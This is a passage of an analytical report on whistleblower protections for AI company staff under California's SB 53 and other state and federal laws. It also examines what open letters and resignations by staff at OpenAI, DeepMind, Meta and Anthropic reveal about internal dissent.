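SB 53 initially offered broader protection. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed a version under which any employee of a developer could report a "critical risk". The definition included cyberattacks in general, not just autonomous ones, but it set a higher casualty threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

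Legislators rewrote dozens of lines of SB 53 between 2 and 5 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In the final text, the provisions on reporting danger apply only to covered employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opposition.

The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy had backed an early draft, and both told the San Francisco Public Press that they regretted the narrower wording. Sophie Luskin similarly called the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow" in Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

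Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against the companies, and that frontier developers had legitimate trade secrets to protect. Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protected people who reported unsafe practices that might be legal. He told the paper he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments.

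Gandhi's concern about trade secrets is weaker because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not leaks to the press. Reports to the attorney general are also exempt from California's public records law. If the law had covered contractors who test models for dangerous abilities, they could have used the same confidential routes. A wider law might still have produced more weak or malicious complaints, but SB 53 already denies protection to people who lack reasonable cause.

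Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk before anything has happened, and any employee may report a violation of the law, such as a false statement about safety or a failure to follow the company's published plan. The Public Press article therefore goes too far when it says that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, employees have protection only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death. The article seems to confuse two definitions. Most "critical safety incidents" require actual harm, but the law uses that term to determine which employees are covered and what companies must report.

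The high threshold for catastrophic risk is a more serious problem. Employees have to judge whether a new kind of accident could do enough harm to meet it, and LawAI worries that this will discourage them from coming forward. For instance, someone at OpenAI who had foreseen the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 would have struggled to argue that it threatened that much harm.

Protecting the employee also does not guarantee that anyone will act on the warning. LawAI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a large developer, although the employee can also sue for damages. SB 1047 relied on the same Labor Code penalty, so the late amendments did not introduce this weakness.

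### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York will rely on its existing employment law to protect whistleblowers. That law protects employees who reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no threshold of 50 casualties. The engineer in the example would therefore have a better case in New York than in California, whatever her job.

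Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's protections for covered employees. It also amends the state's general whistleblower act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of SB 315 violations. The amendment does not specify who must receive the report, so it may protect disclosures to the press or the public, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models.

Congress had not passed a whistleblower law for AI workers by early December 2026. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it would stop companies from using contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration. Gitau,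 Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but warn that it could leave out contractors who test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the idea its best chance of a vote. In October, three House members introduced a separate bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced it in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). As worded, the bill would help people like Kokotajlo, who spoke out after leaving.

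### Reporting a danger and signing a letter

The September signers published an opinion about a bill, which California's whistleblower laws hardly address. To use section 1102.5, an employee has to disclose information about a suspected violation, and the sentences from the letter quoted in the press describe none. SB 1047 would not have helped the signers even if it had been in force, because it protected reports to the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner, not public appeals to the governor. SB 53 has the same limitation. Even on METR's generous reading, the Illinois provision protects only people who reveal a violation.

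A signer who faced punishment would have needed a different kind of law, such as California's ban on employers controlling their workers' political activities. That ban seems a better fit for a letter urging a governor to sign a bill, but it might not have protected someone who revealed confidential information to make the case.

Employees who signed against their company's position therefore had no clear whistleblower protection, which may help explain why some of them withheld their names.

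## Who signed, and what the signatures show about dissent

The published totals differ, but too little to matter much. Tech.co reported 113 signatures, while Axios, which had the exclusive on 9 September, reported around 120. By the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) gave the number as "120+". Axios may have rounded up, or more people may have signed after the first day.

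The San Francisco Standard, as quoted by Tech.co, found that 37 signers worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. That is 33 percent of the 113 signers. The other 76 had left those companies, worked somewhere that did not oppose the bill, such as Anthropic or xAI, or signed anonymously. Some of the anonymous signers may also have worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta, so the true number may be higher than 37.

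By the Standard's figures, about two-thirds of the signers did not visibly contradict a current employer. Tech.co nevertheless wrote that more than a hundred AI workers had "gone up against their employers".

### The best-known signers

Axios and Tech.co picked out six people:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who had left Google
- Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team on the safety of future systems and had moved to Anthropic in May 2024
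- Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic
- Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both resigned from OpenAI
- Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI

None of the six worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta when the letter came out. They gave it most of its prestige, but the 37, whom neither outlet named, had the most to lose. The same pattern appears in the sponsors' press release on the day of the veto, in which they offered journalists interviews with three people from AI companies, including Saunders, all of them former OpenAI employees.

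### One percent of OpenAI, half a percent of DeepMind

Calculating the share of staff who signed requires headcounts, which not all the companies publish. The New York Times' *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024) put OpenAI at more than 1,700 employees in September 2024. TIME reported in 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of its staff, had signed a different letter. That implies a total staff of about 4,000. Meta (2024) reported its headcount at the end of September.

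| Employer | Signers in September 2024 | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | More than 1,700 | Just under 0.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 19 | About 4,000 | About 0.5% |
| Meta | 3 | 72,404 | About 0.004% |

The OpenAI share could be lower. eFinancialCareers cited LinkedIn data showing that the company had more than 3,000 employees in autumn 2024, which would make the share 0.5 percent. LinkedIn figures are probably too high, since anyone can list a company as their employer and people who leave may be slow to update their profiles.

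The Meta figure means very little because most of the company's employees don't work on frontier models. The right comparison would be with its AI researchers alone.

Roughly one OpenAI employee in 113 and one DeepMind employee in 210 signed as a current member of staff. Those who didn't sign may have opposed the bill, as their employers did, but they may also have had no opinion on it, never seen the letter or been afraid to sign. The signatures show that not everyone building the models shared the companies' opposition. They give almost no indication of whether most of those people favoured the bill.

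### Why the count may be too low

Fear is the obvious reason. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to departing employees' equity only four months earlier, and The New York Times reported that the terms still worried staff afterward. Tech.co speculated that the OpenAI signers could face the "wrath" of Sam Altman, the chief executive, but reported no cases of punishment. The anonymous signatures suggest that some signers shared the worry, and others in the same position may not have signed at all.

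Neither Axios nor Tech.co reported how the organisers collected the names. If the organisers relied on friends and colleagues already interested in AI safety, much of the staff may never have had the chance to sign.

Two other letters drew many more signatures. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, 738 of the company's 770 employees (96 percent) signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Everyone at OpenAI knew about the crisis, the signers were siding with their chief executive, and many had a financial stake in keeping the company together.

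TIME's 5 percent figure comes from the other letter, dated 16 May 2024. In it, nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked their leaders to investigate whether militaries were using DeepMind's technology through Google's cloud business, and to cut off any that were. About ten times as many DeepMind staff signed it as signed the SB 1047 letter four months later. The May letter was addressed to management and circulated inside the company, so signing it was safer than publicly telling a governor that Google was wrong.

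The difference probably has causes besides fear. Military work bears on promises that DeepMind's founders got from Google when they sold the company, while SB 1047 was a California bill and DeepMind is based in London. The May letter also achieved little. Four people told TIME that three months later Google had done nothing the signers asked for.

### Why the list may mislead

People choose whether to sign an open letter, so the signers are not a random sample. Those who feel strongly sign, and people who work on safety are more likely to feel strongly. Leike, Olah and Saunders had all worked on making models safe or on understanding what happens inside them. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that they had joined OpenAI to ensure that its systems were safe.

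The press may have picked out safety researchers because they were well known, so the six names may not be representative of the whole list. But if the 15 signers at OpenAI came mostly from safety teams, their signatures would show that specialists in the risk favoured the bill, and would reveal little about the views of the engineers and salespeople who made up the rest of the company. That would weaken the letter as evidence of what "AI workers" think, but not as evidence on whether testing for dangerous abilities is feasible, which a few specialists can judge better than many salespeople.

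The list of supporters also doesn't show how many employees opposed the bill. Some did so publicly. The petition *Open Letter*, which asked Newsom for a veto, had 228 entries by mid-September, most of them from start-up founders, investors, academics and policy groups. Five signers listed OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer. Three were at Meta, one was at Google, and one was Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A sixth, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, signed as a professor at New York University.

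The counts of 37 for the bill and six against it are not a reliable measure of opinion among staff at these companies. The organisers of the September letter sought out AI company employees, while anyone could add a name to the veto petition, and several people appear on it twice. More importantly, an employee who agreed with Google had little reason to sign anything, because Google was already lobbying for a veto. Only a survey that included employees who signed neither document could show how opinion divided.

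The companies said little about the letter in public. Axios restated OpenAI's opposition to the bill, but neither it nor Tech.co carried a reply from any employer. The closest thing to a reply came in August, when an OpenAI spokesperson responded to former employees Saunders and Kokotajlo, saying the company strongly disagreed with their "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends. The silence about the letter is hard to interpret because an employer has good reasons to avoid a public argument with 15 people it still employs.

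### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, AI company staff published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted almost exactly ten times as many first-day signatures as Tech.co had reported for the SB 1047 letter. The count reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026) and nearly 1,400 by September.

The signers warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that work, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Some coverage missed this. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), for example, reported that they had urged the government to slow AI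 development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying they "don't want a pause".

Leike and Olah signed again. This time their chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

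Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to CNN, whose story ABC7 carried. That story reported no endorsement from either company, but Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, so a junior researcher there could hardly have thought of signing as rebellion.

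The tenfold rise doesn't measure dissent, mainly because the OpenAI employees who signed in 2026 were agreeing with the company, while those who signed in 2024 were asking for a law it was trying to stop.

The 2024 letter also differed in supporting a bill that would have imposed enforceable duties on the signers' own employers, whereas the 2026 letter imposed no duties and asked only for tools that governments might never use. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi admired this drafting because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, found the 2026 letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it still played down the danger.

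The companies had also grown. thezvi quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures on the evening of 28 July by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | About 10,200 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | About 10,500 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | About 5,600 |

The OpenAI headcount looks too high. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If the July headcount was between those figures, 4 to 8 percent of OpenAI's staff signed. In LinkedIn data for both years, the share who signed rose from 0.5 to 3.3 percent, nearly sevenfold, so staff growth explains only part of the increase in signatures at OpenAI.

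Some of that probably reflects real alarm. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack only a week before the letter, and automated AI research was much closer than in 2024. But people can become more worried without disagreeing more with their employers, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were voicing the same worry.

The disputes over military contracts are better evidence of open disagreement in 2026. Early that year, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with a letter urging resistance to the military's pressure, while their companies were reportedly negotiating to take the deal Anthropic had refused. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes the letter as unusually blunt for the industry.

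Google later signed a deal anyway, and more than 600 of its employees signed an open letter against it, Fortune (2026) reported in May. That is many times the 37 who signed in 2024, and these employees really were opposing their employer. However, they came from all of Google, and technology workers have protested military use of AI for years in a way they have not protested state legislation. Fortune also reported that 98 percent of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind had voted for a campaign to end military use of Google's AI. That figure covers only union members, so it can't represent DeepMind as a whole.

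### Resignations

Signing a letter takes a minute and carries no risk when the signer's employer agrees with it. Giving up a job is a much bigger sacrifice, so it is better evidence that the person is sincere. The clearest case is Kokotajlo, who also risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

Todor Markov, another OpenAI researcher, resigned in early June 2024 over the exit agreements, not over any particular model. In an internal message seen by The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly misled employees about the terms and argued that they therefore could not be trusted to build artificial general intelligence.

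Resignations vary in how much people give up and how clearly they show dissent. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", but he joined Anthropic the same month, and a researcher of his standing could expect other offers. John Schulman, the co-founder who took over responsibility for Leike's work, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to return to hands-on technical work, so counting his departure as a protest means doubting his stated reason.

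On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit, writing that the people building AI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a more senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at under 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan for avoiding superintelligence that people could not control. He later added that current models posed little such risk. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

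Coxon resigned and Hubinger did not, though they held similar views of the danger. So a resignation can show how strongly one person feels, but the number of resignations is a poor estimate of how many colleagues share the concern.

The share of current employees who sign a petition also leaves out dissenters who have already resigned. Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders all signed the SB 1047 letter, but they had left OpenAI by then, so they are not among the 15 signatories who make up the 0.9 percent. By the time of the letter, 80 percent of OpenAI's employees had joined since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of those who had questioned Altman no longer worked there.
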